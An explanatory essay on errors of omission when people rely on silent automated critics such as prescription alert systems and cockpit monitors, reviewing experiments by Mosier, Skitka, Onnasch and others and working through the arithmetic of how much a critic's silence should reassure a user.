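# Errors of omission when people rely on a silent machine critic

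## What is a silent machine critic, and what is an error of omission?

A machine critic is a program that checks a person's proposed work and reports the faults it finds. A spell checker is an everyday example. Hospitals and general practices use critics for a riskier task, checking prescriptions. The doctor chooses the drug and dose, and the software compares the order with the patient's record. If it finds no fault, it stays silent, showing no warning or comment, and a busy doctor can easily take that silence as approval.

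Suppose a man takes isosorbide mononitrate for angina, and his doctor enters a prescription for sildenafil, a drug for erectile dysfunction. Both drugs widen the blood vessels, and together they can lower blood pressure dangerously. The software should show an alert, but it shows nothing, and the doctor signs the prescription. Fernando and colleagues used this drug pair when they tested four computer systems that about three-quarters of British general practices then ran. *Evaluation of features to support safety and quality in general practice* reports that, of 18 appropriate alerts, the best system showed seven and the worst showed three.

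The absent alert is a miss (a false negative), meaning a real fault that the critic failed to flag. A critic's hit rate is the share of real faults it flags, which ranged from about 17 to 39 percent for those four systems on those 18 cases. An omission error is the doctor's own failure to notice or act on a problem that the machine did not flag. A miss does no harm if the doctor happens to remember the interaction.

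The critic can also raise a false alarm, or false positive, such as an alert against a drug that is safe for the patient. A doctor who drops the drug because of the alert makes a commission error, which means following a wrong warning or recommendation from a machine.

| | The critic warns | The critic is silent |
|---|---|---|
| The order has a fault | a hit | a miss; an omission error if the doctor overlooks the fault too |
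| The order is safe | a false alarm; a commission error if the doctor obeys it | nothing has gone wrong |

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) defines omission errors slightly more narrowly, as cases where users fail to notice a problem because the software did not alert them to it. This causal link is hard to establish in any single case, since the doctor might have overlooked the interaction on a paper chart as well. A count of omission errors therefore means little without an unaided baseline, which is how well people do the same task on the same cases with no machine help. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) describes a pattern that this comparison can reveal, in which a radar operator misses a target that the computer failed to highlight, although he would have spotted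 it on a plain screen.

The literature commonly uses two terms for the habit behind such errors. Automation bias means using a machine's cues in place of one's own search and checking, or in the wording that Lyell and colleagues quote, "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Complacency means checking a machine, or the thing it watches, less than the situation calls for. Alberdi and colleagues find no general agreement on what complacency is or how to measure it, and they cite Neville Moray's complaint that calling operators complacent blames them when the problem often lies in the tool.

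### Who goes first

A program can give its opinion before or after the person decides. Harrison and Johnson's system for planning anesthetics, described in Rennels and Miller's *Artificial intelligence research in anesthesia and intensive care* (1988), gave its opinion first. The anesthetist typed in the clinical details and got back a list of recommendations, such as "avoid vasopressors" or "use cricoid pressure". The system produced the list from roughly a thousand rules, most of which linked one feature of the patient to one piece of advice. Some of the advice could be contradictory, and the anesthetist had to resolve the conflicts.

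Prescription alerts are human-first, meaning the person proposes something before the machine comments or stays silent. In Lyell and colleagues' experiment on medical students, the simulated system could show an alert only after the student had entered a prescription. General practices in England and Wales have had this kind of critic since 2014, according to *Using sociotechnical theory to understand medication safety work in primary care*. The critic's messages pop up at the point of prescribing, and prescribers can reject them.

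ONCOCIN, a program that advised doctors on cancer treatment, worked in both orders. At first it suggested a treatment, which the doctor could then change. *Critiquing systems for decision support* (Irandoust, 2006), a review for the Canadian defense research agency, reports that the doctors' most frequent complaint was that they were tired of overriding the program, even though their own plans might differ only slightly from its suggestions. The designers, Langlotz and Shortliffe, therefore reversed the order. The doctor entered a plan first, and the program compared it with its own and commented only if the difference was large enough to mention.

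Langlotz and Shortliffe changed the order because doctors found the old one annoying. That reason doesn't depend on the new order making doctors more careful, so whether it does needs separate evidence.

### Reliance and compliance

Joachim Meyer's 2004 paper *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* distinguishes between two ways people can follow a warning system, compliance (acting because the machine warns) and reliance (holding back because it is silent). Most later work on silence depends on this distinction.

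Suppose a cockpit light warns of ice in the carburetor, which can make an engine fail. A pilot who turns on the carburetor heat when the light comes on is complying, and one who leaves the heat off because the light is dark is relying. A third pilot who leaves the heat off after checking the instruments herself is not relying on the light, though an observer would see the same behavior. In their account of Meyer's terms, Alberdi and colleagues say explicitly that the inaction must result from the machine's silence and not merely coincide with it. Reliance is harder to study than compliance partly because it leaves no action to record.

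Compliance and reliance may be separate dimensions of trust in a machine, rather than products of one general trust that rise and fall together. Meyer's earlier experiment, *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), gave a first hint of this, and interviews in a large hospital in the English West Midlands fit the idea rather well. For *A qualitative study of prescribing errors among multi-professional prescribers* (2020), Alshahrani, Marriott and Cox interviewed 23 doctors, nurses and pharmacists who prescribed through the hospital's electronic system. Prescribers said they clicked alerts away without conscious judgment because there were too many. They also said they expected the system to step in if they were about to make a mistake, and felt that this expectation made them complacent. So their compliance with alerts had weakened while their reliance on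 the system to catch mistakes was still strong. These are self-reports, and they don't show how many errors followed.

Alberdi and colleagues point out that Meyer's terms correspond to the two kinds of error. Undue compliance produces commission errors, and undue reliance produces omission errors. In the second case, the machine misses a fault, the person takes no action because no warning came, and the fault goes uncorrected.

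Relying on a critic that catches nearly everything may be sensible even if it occasionally leads to an error of omission, so such an error doesn't by itself show that the reliance was undue. A person can also fail to act on an unannounced problem without having relied on the machine, for instance because dealing with a string of false alarms used up the time for looking. Alberdi and colleagues insist on this point, and found in their work on breast screening that computer aids could induce errors in readers who said they mistrusted the tool.

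### Where the idea of a critic came from

The early critics came out of medical artificial intelligence in the 1980s. The best known is ATTENDING, Perry Miller's research program for anesthesia. Miller (1983), in *Medical Plan-Analysis*, contrasted it with systems that simulate a physician's decisions and so end up trying to tell the physician how to practice. The physician entered the patient's details, the operation and a plan for the anesthetic, and ATTENDING produced a discussion of that plan in English prose. In an example from Rennels and Miller, the patient has severe asthma and may have low blood volume, and the physician proposes to induce anesthesia with thiopental. The critique names two risks, bronchospasm and low blood pressure, and offers ketamine as an alternative that helps with both.

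ATTENDING was a critic, but not a silent one. It wrote a discussion of the pros and cons of the plan it received, so its users did not have to work out what a blank screen meant. Silence became important with critics that produce output only when they find fault. Barry Silverman, in a passage that Irandoust quotes, thought such critics were well suited to cockpits and control rooms, where a critic would be "silently observing the human process, and only interrupting when a problem arises".

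Silverman also supplied what became the usual definition of a critiquing system. *Engineering expert critics for cooperative systems* (Silverman and Wenig, 1993) defines it as a system that takes a problem statement and the user's proposed solution, and returns a critique of what seems wrong with the solution. An expert system, by contrast, takes only the problem and returns its own answer. Irandoust separates two methods of critiquing. A differential critic computes its own solution, compares it with the user's and reports the differences that exceed some threshold, as ONCOCIN did. An analytical critic checks the user's work against a set of rules and flags any violations, without computing a solution.

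The analytical method allows a critic to work with limited knowledge, which was a large part of its appeal. Silverman and Wenig observe that most critics could not do the whole task on their own, just as a spell checker cannot write a memo, and they don't need to. HYDRA, a critic for kitchen design, had just 24 critique rules, but in a study that Irandoust cites, its comments helped professional designers as well as amateurs. Builders of expert systems had struggled with brittle cases, which are cases the designers did not foresee and the machine lacks the knowledge to handle. A critic seemed to offer a way around this difficulty, since the human would solve the problem and the machine would contribute what it could.

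However, a critic doesn't comment on a fault if none of its rules cover it. Its silence can therefore mean either that the work is sound or that the critic lacks the relevant rule. This ambiguity comes from the same limited knowledge that makes critics easy to build and widely usable.

### Three meanings of silence

When the doctor enters the sildenafil and sees no alert, the blank screen could mean that the critic checked the order and passed it. The doctor will probably assume this, but a passed order may still differ from what the critic would have recommended. A differential critic passes anything that falls within its threshold. The programs that Silverman and Wenig describe contain a component that decides whether a difference is worth reporting to the user, so the machine may have found a difference and not shown it.

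The blank screen could also mean that the fault lay outside what the critic checks. JANUS, another kitchen critic, had rules about bad spatial arrangements and, as Irandoust notes, did not identify every possible problem in a kitchen. A user who knows the rules can allow for that, but users often don't know them. Lyell and colleagues told their participants that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and did not tell them which types of error the system would check for.

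Missing data can have the same effect as missing rules. Prescribers told Alshahrani and colleagues that drugs prescribed by specialists, including HIV medicines, may not appear in a patient's record, and an interaction check that relies on the record can't flag a clash with a drug the record doesn't list. In a study by Kuilboer and colleagues, which Irandoust summarizes, human reviewers played the part of the critic, commenting on general practitioners' work from the information in the records. Over 87 visits, the reviewers asked 90 times for further information, and the practitioners supplied it for 64 percent of the requests. Three-quarters of the comments then stood unchanged, which Kuilboer's group took as encouraging for critics that have to work from incomplete records. But the reviewers also made 15 new comments, on points where they had been silent until they received the missing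 information.

A critic may also be silent because it is not working. Someone may have switched off a class of alerts in the local settings, or an error in how the system codes drugs and conditions may have disabled a rule. Some designers have tried to make such failures visible. Rennels and Miller describe a respiratory alarm system that displays "No O2 signal" if the gas tube is connected, the oxygen readings are no higher than in ordinary air, and the patient seems to be taking up no oxygen. Without a rule like this, the system could be silent both when a sensor has failed and when the patient is stable.

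The doctor sees the same blank screen in all of these situations. It is a reason to think the prescription safe only if the critic is working and checks for the fault in question. The strength of that reason depends on the critic's hit rate and on how often such orders contain faults.

Supporters of critics reply that the person was never meant to depend on the silence. Irandoust suggests that because the critic does not take over the problem-solving, "the user stays in charge and vigilant". Alberdi and colleagues are more doubtful. They warn that making users commit to a provisional decision before they see the machine's prompts might fail to restore a full search, or might even shorten the search by adding to time pressure.

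Being in charge may not make a doctor vigilant. The human-first order guarantees that the doctor writes the prescription, but not that the doctor looks for errors in it. A skeptical reader can dispute a bad recommendation from a machine-first system because it appears on the screen, but when a critic misses an error, there is nothing on the screen to dispute. Does proposing first keep people checking, or do they come to rely on the critic's silence as they once relied on the machine's advice?

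## What did Mosier and Skitka find?

The founding experiments on omission errors come from aviation, where Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka spent much of the 1990s studying what people do when an automated aid is wrong. Mosier worked at NASA's Ames Research Center and later at San Francisco State University, and Skitka is a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago. The aids in their experiments told people what was happening and what to do about it. They weren't critics, because nobody submitted a plan for them to review. The work matters here because one experiment measured how many problems people overlook with an aid that they would have caught without it, which interviews with prescribers can't show.

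### Pilots in a simulator

In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) tested pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens have replaced most of the dials. The pilots flew simulated flights in which they could make both omission and commission errors. The paper also contains the definition of automation bias that Lyell and colleagues quote, about replacing vigilant information seeking.

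The experimenters also varied how accountable the pilots were for their performance, expecting more accountable pilots to check more. Varying accountability made no significant difference. But when Mosier and colleagues went back over the data, they found that some pilots felt accountable regardless of what the experimenters had told them. Those pilots were significantly more likely to double-check the automation against other cues, and they made fewer errors.

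The experiment directly tested whether holding people accountable makes them check, and did not find that it does. The link between checking and felt accountability came from an analysis done after the fact, and it may exist only because careful pilots tend both to check and to describe themselves as accountable.

The most vivid result from the pilot trials was a commission error. *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (Aviation Today, 2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. The crew-alerting system gave a false alert of an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators would show a real fire, but almost all of them shut down an engine anyway. On a questionnaire afterwards, the pilots said that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that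 without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

So the pilots knew the right rule but did not follow it. Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots were likely to "remember" cues that they had expected to see but that had not been there. Such false memories are a problem for any study that asks people how they use a machine. A doctor, for example, may sincerely recall checking an order that he only glanced at.

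Skitka acknowledged that her group had been assuming that automation lowers vigilance. To test this for omission errors, the researchers also had to compare people doing the same task with and without the aid.

### Eighty students, with and without a monitor

Skitka describes the experiment in detail in *Automation*, her final report to NASA. She, Mosier and Mark Burdick of NASA Ames also published it in 1999 as *Does Automation Bias Decision-making?* Eighty undergraduates took part for course credit. Each sat alone at a computer running a simplified flight simulation on a screen divided into four quarters.

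In the top right, the student used a joystick to keep a moving circle centered on a symbol for the aircraft. This task was continuous and demanded the most attention. In the bottom right, a pink square moved slowly across a map from left to right. Whenever it touched a red or blue triangle (a "waypoint"), the student had to press the button of the matching color, as if radioing in a position. The bottom left had four gauges with red zones at both ends. If one gauge entered a red zone, the student had to press its button, or a reset button if three did so together. A gauge returned to normal after ten seconds if the student didn't respond.

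The top left quarter was for the automated monitor. It stayed empty for half the students. For the other half, the monitor announced events as they happened and recommended what to do. The experimenters told these aided students that the monitor was not completely reliable and might miss some events, whereas the gauges and the map were always accurate.

After training and two practice runs, each student flew eight trials of a little over eight minutes. The trials contained 100 events, about one every 40 seconds: 22 waypoints, 22 triple-gauge resets and 56 single-gauge alarms. The monitor handled 88 of them correctly. It gave a wrong instruction on six and was silent on another six, twice for each type of event. Its hit rate was therefore 94 percent.

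The experiment centers on those six unannounced events. Unaided students got no prompts for any event, so these six were ordinary to them. For aided students, they were the rare occasions when the monitor failed to flag something plainly visible elsewhere on the screen. Skitka scored a miss only if the student did nothing at all, because even a wrong button press showed that the student had noticed something.

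Aided students missed an average of 2.44 of the six events, compared with 0.18 for unaided students. The difference is very large, about one and a half times the typical spread between individual students. Suppose the aided students would have missed events only as often as the unaided ones if they had worked without the monitor. Then, as a rough estimate, the monitor's presence accounts for more than nine in ten of their misses, though nobody can tell which ones.

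Yet the aided students did better over the whole session, responding correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for the unaided students.

| What the monitor did | Events | Correct with the monitor | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a correct prompt | 88 | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Was silent | 6 | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| Gave a wrong prompt | 6 | 2.08 | about 6 |
| All events | 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

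(The "about 6" follows by subtraction. A wrong prompt can't mislead a student who never sees it.)

Correct prompts helped the aided students get about 11 more events right. They missed a little over two more events when the aid was silent, and got nearly four more wrong when its prompts were wrong. Whether the aid is worth using depends on what the events are. The simulation counted every event as one point, but in a real cockpit a failure the automation does not detect could easily matter more than a late radio call.

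Skitka remarks that the aided students performed almost exactly at the level of the automation, which was right on 88 of the 100 events. A student who ignored the gauges and the map and just followed the monitor would have scored 88. The aided students also had the gauges and the map, both perfectly accurate, yet they scored less than one point higher. They caught some of the monitor's mistakes but made errors on about five of the events it had announced correctly.

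In the table, unaided students got about 18 percent of the 88 ordinary events wrong but missed only 3 percent of the six unannounced ones, although they could not tell the two kinds apart. Most of the gap probably comes from the scoring. Skitka counted a wrong button press as an error on the ordinary events but accepted any button press on the unannounced ones. The mix of events also differed slightly. The 3 percent therefore covers only the unannounced events that drew no response from unaided students, and their full error rate would be higher. The comparison between aided and unaided students on these six events still holds, because she scored both groups the same way.

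### A mistake in the report

In the discussion section of the NASA report, Skitka writes that the aided students had "only a 65% accuracy rate" on the six unannounced events, and the abstract of *Automation* repeats this figure. It can't be right if the students missed 2.44 of the six events (41 percent), because they would then have noticed 59 percent.

The evidence favors 59 percent. The totals in the table add up to exactly 88.67 only if the aided students noticed 3.56 of the six events. Aviation Today's summary of the 1999 journal paper also gives a miss rate of 41 percent with the monitor and 3 percent without it. The same summary gives 65 percent as the *error* rate of students who received a wrong prompt. This matches the NASA report, in which aided students followed 3.92 of the six wrong prompts, or 65 percent. It looks as if a commission error rate was misreported as an accuracy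 rate in a sentence about omission errors.

The slip doesn't change the conclusion, because the gap between the groups is huge with either figure. But it matters to anyone who wants to use the number, for example to estimate how many of a machine's misses a person will catch.

Commission errors were more common than omission errors in this experiment. Only one aided student resisted all six wrong prompts, and nearly a quarter followed every one. But these figures have no unaided baseline, because students without the aid received no prompts. The omission result can be compared directly between the two groups, so it is stronger evidence that the aid changed how people behaved.

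### Distrust did not prevent the misses

Skitka's questionnaire, which the students filled in after the last trial, doesn't support a simple version of the explanation that they trusted the monitor too much. Aided students estimated on average that the monitor had announced about 81 percent of events, when it had announced 94 percent. Only three of the 40 called it fully reliable, and those three gave estimates elsewhere on the form that implied some failures.

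The typical aided student believed that the monitor failed to announce nearly one event in five, knew that the gauges were always right, and still missed two events in five when the monitor was silent. The mistrustful breast-screening readers in Alberdi and colleagues' work were similar. People's opinion of a machine is evidently a poor predictor of how much they check it.

Differences between the students partly suggest the opposite. Skitka correlated their answers with their errors, using the usual scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relation.

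| What the student reported | Correlation with omission errors | Correlation with commission errors |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor made my responses more accurate | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| The monitor let me off-load responsibility | 0.44 | 0.66 |
| Estimated share of events it failed to announce | −0.32 | −0.28 |
| Estimated share of events with a wrong instruction | −0.35 | −0.44 |

Students who valued the monitor and handed responsibility to it made more errors of both kinds. Students who thought it failed often made fewer, although neither correlation in the third row reached statistical significance. At one point Skitka reverses these results, writing that participants who found the monitor most reliable were the least likely to make errors. The negative signs mean the opposite. Here she treats a high estimate of the monitor's failures as a high estimate of its reliability.

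Even when read correctly, the correlations don't establish that suspicion of the monitor protects people. The students gave their estimates at the end, by which time those who had been watching the gauges would have noticed more of the monitor's failures. Good checking could therefore have caused the low opinion of the monitor, rather than the reverse. The exact sizes of the correlations are also uncertain, because the analysis included 39 students.

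### Automation bias as a shortcut

Mosier and Skitka think people make omission errors because they are trying to save mental effort. Waiting for a monitor that announces most events is easier than scanning four gauges and a map while steering with a joystick, so people begin to use its prompts as their signal to act. "People like to take short cuts," Skitka told Aviation Today. Psychologists call such a shortcut a heuristic, a rule of thumb that usually gives the right answer with less effort. On this account, the shortcut leads to an omission error when the monitor fails to announce an event that needs a response.

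The magazine lists three other possible influences. One is social loafing, people's tendency to work less hard in a group than alone, which may also occur when their teammate is a computer. People may also feel less responsible for a task that they share. And they may treat the computer as an authority and obey it.

Obedience explains commission errors much better than omission errors, because there is no order to obey when the monitor is silent. Shared responsibility explains the missed events fairly well, since the students who most agreed that the monitor let them off-load responsibility also missed more events. But this is again a correlation with answers the students gave afterwards.

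Two other results seem not to fit the shortcut account. The aided students found the task just as difficult as the unaided students did, reported the same effort, and tracked no better. If the monitor saved effort, one might expect the aided students to report trying less hard, or to use the spare attention to track better.

I don't think these results count for much against it, or rather, the questionnaire was too blunt to test it.

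The effort questions asked whether students had tried to improve their tracking and to respond faster to waypoints and gauges. A student could truthfully agree with all of them and still have scanned the gauges less often.

The experiment also can't show what an aided student was doing when she missed a gauge. She may not have looked at it, or she may have looked and assumed that the monitor would prompt her if the reading mattered. In both cases, the record shows only that she didn't press a button. Later researchers studied this question by measuring where people look, and some of them attribute these errors more to attention than to saving mental effort.

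### Later studies

The omission errors have been easy to reproduce. In a follow-up with the same simulation, Skitka gave the monitor to 144 other students, who missed an average of 1.85 of six unannounced events. The follow-up had no unaided group, so it repeated the finding that people miss unannounced events but not the comparison that attributed the misses to the aid. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) reported that pairs missed such events as often as people working alone.

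Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the field in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and concluded that imperfect aids lead both experts and novices to make omission and commission errors. This answers the worry that the undergraduates in the 1999 experiment, who were earning course credit, had little reason to care about simulated gauges.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) covers nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks from their own work. Other studies of that kind did find the bias, but their evidence was much weaker than the evidence from studies of paid online workers judging matters they knew nothing about. The survey deals with people reviewing AI recommendations, so it bears more directly on commission errors than on errors people make when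 the machine stays silent. Still, it is a reason not to apply the 41 percent figure to doctors or engineers.

Research on current AI systems has added relatively little about how people respond to a system's silence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites evidence of automation bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, but its evidence that people overlook problems a system fails to flag comes from older automation without AI. Experimental design is part of the reason. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compared the United States Military Academy with the general public, measured how often people followed incorrect AI advice. It could not measure omission errors because participants had no opportunity to correct anything before the advice arrived. To observe omission errors, an experimenter has to let participants act without a prompt and record when they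 fail to do so.

### How the monitor differed from a critic

The 1999 experiment is good evidence that an aid can cause people to miss things, because the students faced the same events on the same displays and the experimenters decided who had the monitor. Skitka also concludes that the errors do not come from "a general tendency toward complacency". She is right that the students were not simply inattentive, since those without the monitor missed almost nothing. But the students with the monitor still seem to have been complacent in the sense that they checked too little, and the monitor caused this.

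The result applies less clearly to a critic. The monitor was a machine-first aid, whereas a doctor who enters a prescription has already thought about the patient and may have noticed a dangerous interaction. The experiment had no comparable step, so it can't show whether that earlier thinking protects her.

The faults were also unusually easy to see. A gauge in the red zone needs no interpretation, and the students only had to look at it within ten seconds. Finding a bad drug combination takes knowledge that a doctor may lack or fail to recall. If doctors working without software already overlook many such combinations, relying on a silent critic could add fewer misses than relying on the monitor did for the students, even if the doctors stopped checking altogether.

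A critic's silence may also be more misleading than the monitor's, because it comes right after a person submits a particular piece of work and is therefore easier to take for approval. The monitor was silent whenever there was nothing to announce, and a student could miss a gauge without thinking the monitor had approved anything.

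## When is it reasonable to treat silence as approval?

A doctor who sees no alert and signs the prescription may be acting reasonably. Anyone who knows how often her prescriptions contain faults, and how often the critic flags faulty and sound ones, can calculate the chance that an unflagged prescription is faulty.

### The risk that remains

Suppose a doctor writes 1,000 prescriptions, of which 100 have a fault. The critic flags 80 of the faulty ones and is silent on the other 20. It also wrongly flags 90 of the 900 sound prescriptions and is silent on the other 810. The critic is therefore silent on 830 prescriptions, of which 20 are faulty. That is 2.4 percent, compared with 10 percent of all the prescriptions.

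In general, let p be the share of prescriptions with a fault, h the critic's hit rate, and f its false alarm rate, meaning the share of sound prescriptions that it flags. Then

chance of a fault after silence = p(1 − h) / [p(1 − h) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

The example uses p = 0.10, h = 0.80 and f = 0.10. The false-alarm rate has little effect on the remaining risk, which would be 2.2 percent with no false alarms and 4.3 percent if the critic flagged half of all sound prescriptions. The hit rate matters far more. If it were 17 percent, as in the worst of the British general-practice systems, the remaining risk would be 9.3 percent, and silence would be nearly worthless as evidence. If someone has switched the critic off, h and f are both zero and the risk stays at p.

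With the better critic, a doctor can reasonably relax somewhat. If a careful second look finds 60 percent of faults, it would find 60 among 1,000 prescriptions that no critic has reviewed, but about 14 among 1,000 that the critic has passed. The same work would bring about a quarter of the benefit. Without a critic, the second look is worthwhile if the harm from a missed fault outweighs the effort of looking by more than about 17 to 1. After the critic's silence, the ratio has to be about 69 to 1. The harm from a dangerous drug interaction easily exceeds that ratio, but the harm from a misspelled word in a memo probably doesn't.

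### What the person and the critic miss together

A hospital will also want to know what share of all faults gets past both the doctor and the critic. Let d be the share of unflagged faults that the doctor catches herself, and c the share of correct warnings that she heeds. Then

share of faults missed = (1 − h)(1 − d) + h(1 − c)

The first term covers faults that both the critic and the doctor miss, and the second covers faults that the critic flags but the doctor dismisses.

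Suppose a doctor catches 60 percent of faults unaided, and so misses 40 percent. She then gets a critic with a hit rate of 80 percent and heeds every correct warning, so c = 1. If she checks as well as before, d stays at 60 percent, and together they miss 0.2 × 0.4, or 8 percent. If she checks less carefully and d falls to 20 percent, they miss 0.2 × 0.8, or 16 percent. That is twice as many, but still far fewer than the 40 percent she missed alone.

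If she stops checking altogether, d is zero and the share of faults missed is 1 − h, so she gains only if the critic's hit rate exceeds her own unaided detection rate. She catches 60 percent of faults unaided, so a critic that catches 80 percent would leave her better off. One that catches 50 percent would leave her worse off unless she still caught at least a fifth of the faults it didn't flag.

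Dismissing warnings makes the test harder to pass. For someone who no longer checks, the hit rate h multiplied by c, the share of correct warnings they act on, has to exceed their unaided detection rate. With h at 80 percent, dismissing a quarter of the correct warnings lowers that product to 60 percent, which eliminates the gain over unaided detection. The hospital prescribers who clicked alerts away while relying on the system to catch their mistakes may have been lowering both c and d.

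A more sensitive critic doesn't necessarily help. Alberdi and colleagues point out that a higher hit rate usually brings more false alarms, which take time and attention. Suppose the hit rate rises from 80 to 90 percent, but the extra false alarms lead the doctor to dismiss 15 percent of correct warnings. With d at 20 percent, the share of faults missed rises from 16 to 21.5 percent.

### An experiment with four hit rates

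*Operators' Adaptation to Imperfect Automation* (Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey, 2014) provides data for the second formula. Sixty-five engineering students watched four engine gauges while steering a cursor and managing fuel tanks. One group worked without an alarm. The other four groups had alarms that differed in hit rate but never gave a false alarm. Each student faced 48 gauge failures in half an hour.

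Students without an alarm caught 73.2 percent of the failures. The table compares how the other groups did with how they would have done if they had caught unannounced failures at the same rate. The last column gives the value of d implied by the results, assuming the students dealt with every failure the alarm announced.

| Alarm's hit rate | Caught by person and alarm together | Expected with unchanged checking | Implied d |
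|---|---|---|---|
| 68.75% | 90.7% | 91.6% | 70% |
| 75% | 92.5% | 93.3% | 70% |
| 87.5% | 93.3% | 96.7% | 46% |
| 93.75% | 95.8% | 98.3% | 33% |

All four alarm groups did significantly better than the students without an alarm. Students with the two weaker alarms apparently caught unannounced failures almost as well as those with no alarm, but students with the two stronger alarms seem to have checked much less. As a result, raising the hit rate by 25 percentage points improved the joint result by only about five, and the differences among the four alarm groups were not statistically significant.

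The 33 percent figure is uncertain because students with the best alarm faced only three unannounced failures each. On average, they missed two of the 48 failures. If both of those were unannounced, they caught one in three. But if the alarm had announced one of them, they caught two in three, which is close to the unaided rate. The alarm didn't identify the faulty gauge, so a student could easily have failed to reset one in time. Eye tracking provides better evidence that these students checked less, because the groups with the most reliable alarms looked at the gauges least.

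At 68.75 percent, the weakest alarm fell below the break-even point of 73.2 percent. Students who left the gauges entirely to it would have done worse than those with no alarm. Instead, the students with this alarm came to look at the gauges about as much as those without one, and their steering got worse over the half hour while every other group's improved.

Onnasch and colleagues relate this result to Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon's review of 22 studies, which estimated that automation does more harm than good when its reliability is below about 70 percent. The break-even condition is a reason not to apply that figure to critics in general. A critic that catches 40 percent of faults is a poor substitute for a person who catches 73 percent, but it could help a great deal if people working alone catch only 20 percent.

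### If first drafts get worse

A doctor who expects the critic to catch her mistakes may enter prescriptions less carefully. If the share of faulty prescriptions rises from 10 to 25 percent and the critic performs as before, the chance that a prescription is faulty when the critic stays silent rises from 2.4 to 6.9 percent.

The effect on the total number of missed faults is worse. Without the critic, the doctor wrote 100 faulty prescriptions in every 1,000 and missed 40 of them. With the critic, she writes 250, and if d has fallen to 20 percent, she and the critic together miss 16 percent of those, which is again 40. The critic flags 200 faults, which makes it look useful, but patients are no safer than before. To reveal this, an evaluation would have to measure both the faults the critic catches and how many faults people make before and after the critic is introduced.

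### Misses that cluster

Both formulas use averages, but a critic's misses are rarely spread evenly. Suppose the critic with the 80 percent hit rate catches every fault its rules cover but misses every clash with specialist drugs that are missing from the patient's record. Of the 1,000 prescriptions, 100 are for patients who take such drugs, and 20 of those prescriptions have a clash. The critic catches the other 80 faults.

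Over all 1,000 prescriptions, the risk after silence is still 2.4 percent. But it is zero for the 900 ordinary patients and about 22 percent for the 100 patients on specialist drugs. The risk for the specialist group was 20 percent before the check. It rises slightly because the critic flags a few of the group's sound prescriptions and none of its faulty ones, so faulty prescriptions make up a larger share of those it doesn't flag. A doctor who relies on the average will be too careful with ordinary patients and will trust silence far too much for patients on specialist drugs.

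Clustering also affects d. Someone who catches 60 percent of all faults may catch a smaller share of those the critic misses, because those may be the hard ones. Suppose this doctor catches 70 percent of the faults the critic covers but only 20 percent of the specialist clashes. Her overall rate is still 60 percent, but with the critic she would miss 16 percent of all faults, even if she stayed just as careful. She would miss 8 percent if she caught 60 percent of the specialist clashes, and much less than that if she were good at catching them.

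Current AI models can miss things in this way. In *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) generated 64 written radiology cases, each combining a lung nodule with an unrelated emergency such as a tension pneumothorax, in which trapped air collapses a lung. When asked to report all clinically significant findings, four models reported the emergency almost every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o reported the emergency in 8 percent of cases, GPT-4o mini in 9 percent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48 percent and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53 percent. The models completed the requested work-up in 91 percent of cases.

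A critic with a narrow assignment is in much the same position as these models, although they were not reviewing anyone's work. If its instructions are to check doses, it may not mention a drug interaction that it would have reported under broader instructions. Testing it on dosing errors would produce an excellent hit rate but would not reveal such omissions.

The size of the gap also varies by model in ways a user could hardly guess. In a smaller test with 24 of the cases, GPT-5 left out the emergency in every valid response to the nodule request, while Claude Opus 4.8 nearly always included it, even when the instructions forbade mentioning anything other than the nodule.

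People can have the same blind spots as a machine critic. Shin cites a study in which 11 of 12 ophthalmologists missed signs of iron toxicity when they were asked whether the patient had a melanoma. If a doctor and a critic are both concentrating on a nodule and the doctor notices nothing else wrong, the critic's silence adds very little evidence that nothing else is wrong.

Broader instructions helped. Shin gave a second model 24 reports by GPT-4o mini, all of which omitted the emergency, and told it to flag any missing critical finding. The second model caught all 24 omissions and raised false alarms on three of 24 similar cases that contained no emergency. This is promising, but a model with a true hit rate of about 88 percent could also catch all 24. The second model also read the findings in written descriptions, which is easier than spotting them in a scan.

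### Complacency or good sense?

If some relaxation is rational, a missed fault doesn't prove that anyone was complacent. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki developed this objection. An operator with several things to watch can't look at all of them constantly, so even the best schedule of checks will miss some signals. A researcher who claims complacency has to show that the operator checked less often than the best schedule requires.

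The earlier calculation shows why the standard matters. If missing a fault is 50 times as bad as taking a second look, a doctor who skips the second look when the critic is silent is behaving optimally, even though one in 42 of the prescriptions she signs this way is faulty. If missing a fault is 1,000 times as bad, the same behavior is complacent, although the number of omission errors is the same.

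*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applies this standard to earlier data from a flight simulation. In the model, people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it less efficiently than others did, but they became more efficient over time. The paper considers this improvement inconsistent with complacency. That seems too generous, because people who were learning could still have been looking too little throughout.

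Oddly, the model's best schedule is also the same however reliable the automation is. In the prescription example, a higher hit rate makes a second look less valuable. Both can be true if a miss is so much worse than the effort of a glance that looking is always worthwhile, but then the judgment about complacency depends heavily on how the modeler weighted misses against glances.

Skitka's experiment set no such costs, so it can't show directly whether her students fell short of the optimum. Some indirect evidence suggests they did. Students without the monitor caught nearly all the unannounced events and steered just as well, so the aided students could apparently have checked more closely with little harm to their steering. In the experiment by Onnasch and colleagues, reliable alarms also freed students' attention, but these students steered no better than those without an alarm. Onnasch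 and colleagues suggest that the students were already steering as well as they could. If so, looking away from the gauges gained them nothing that the experiment measured.

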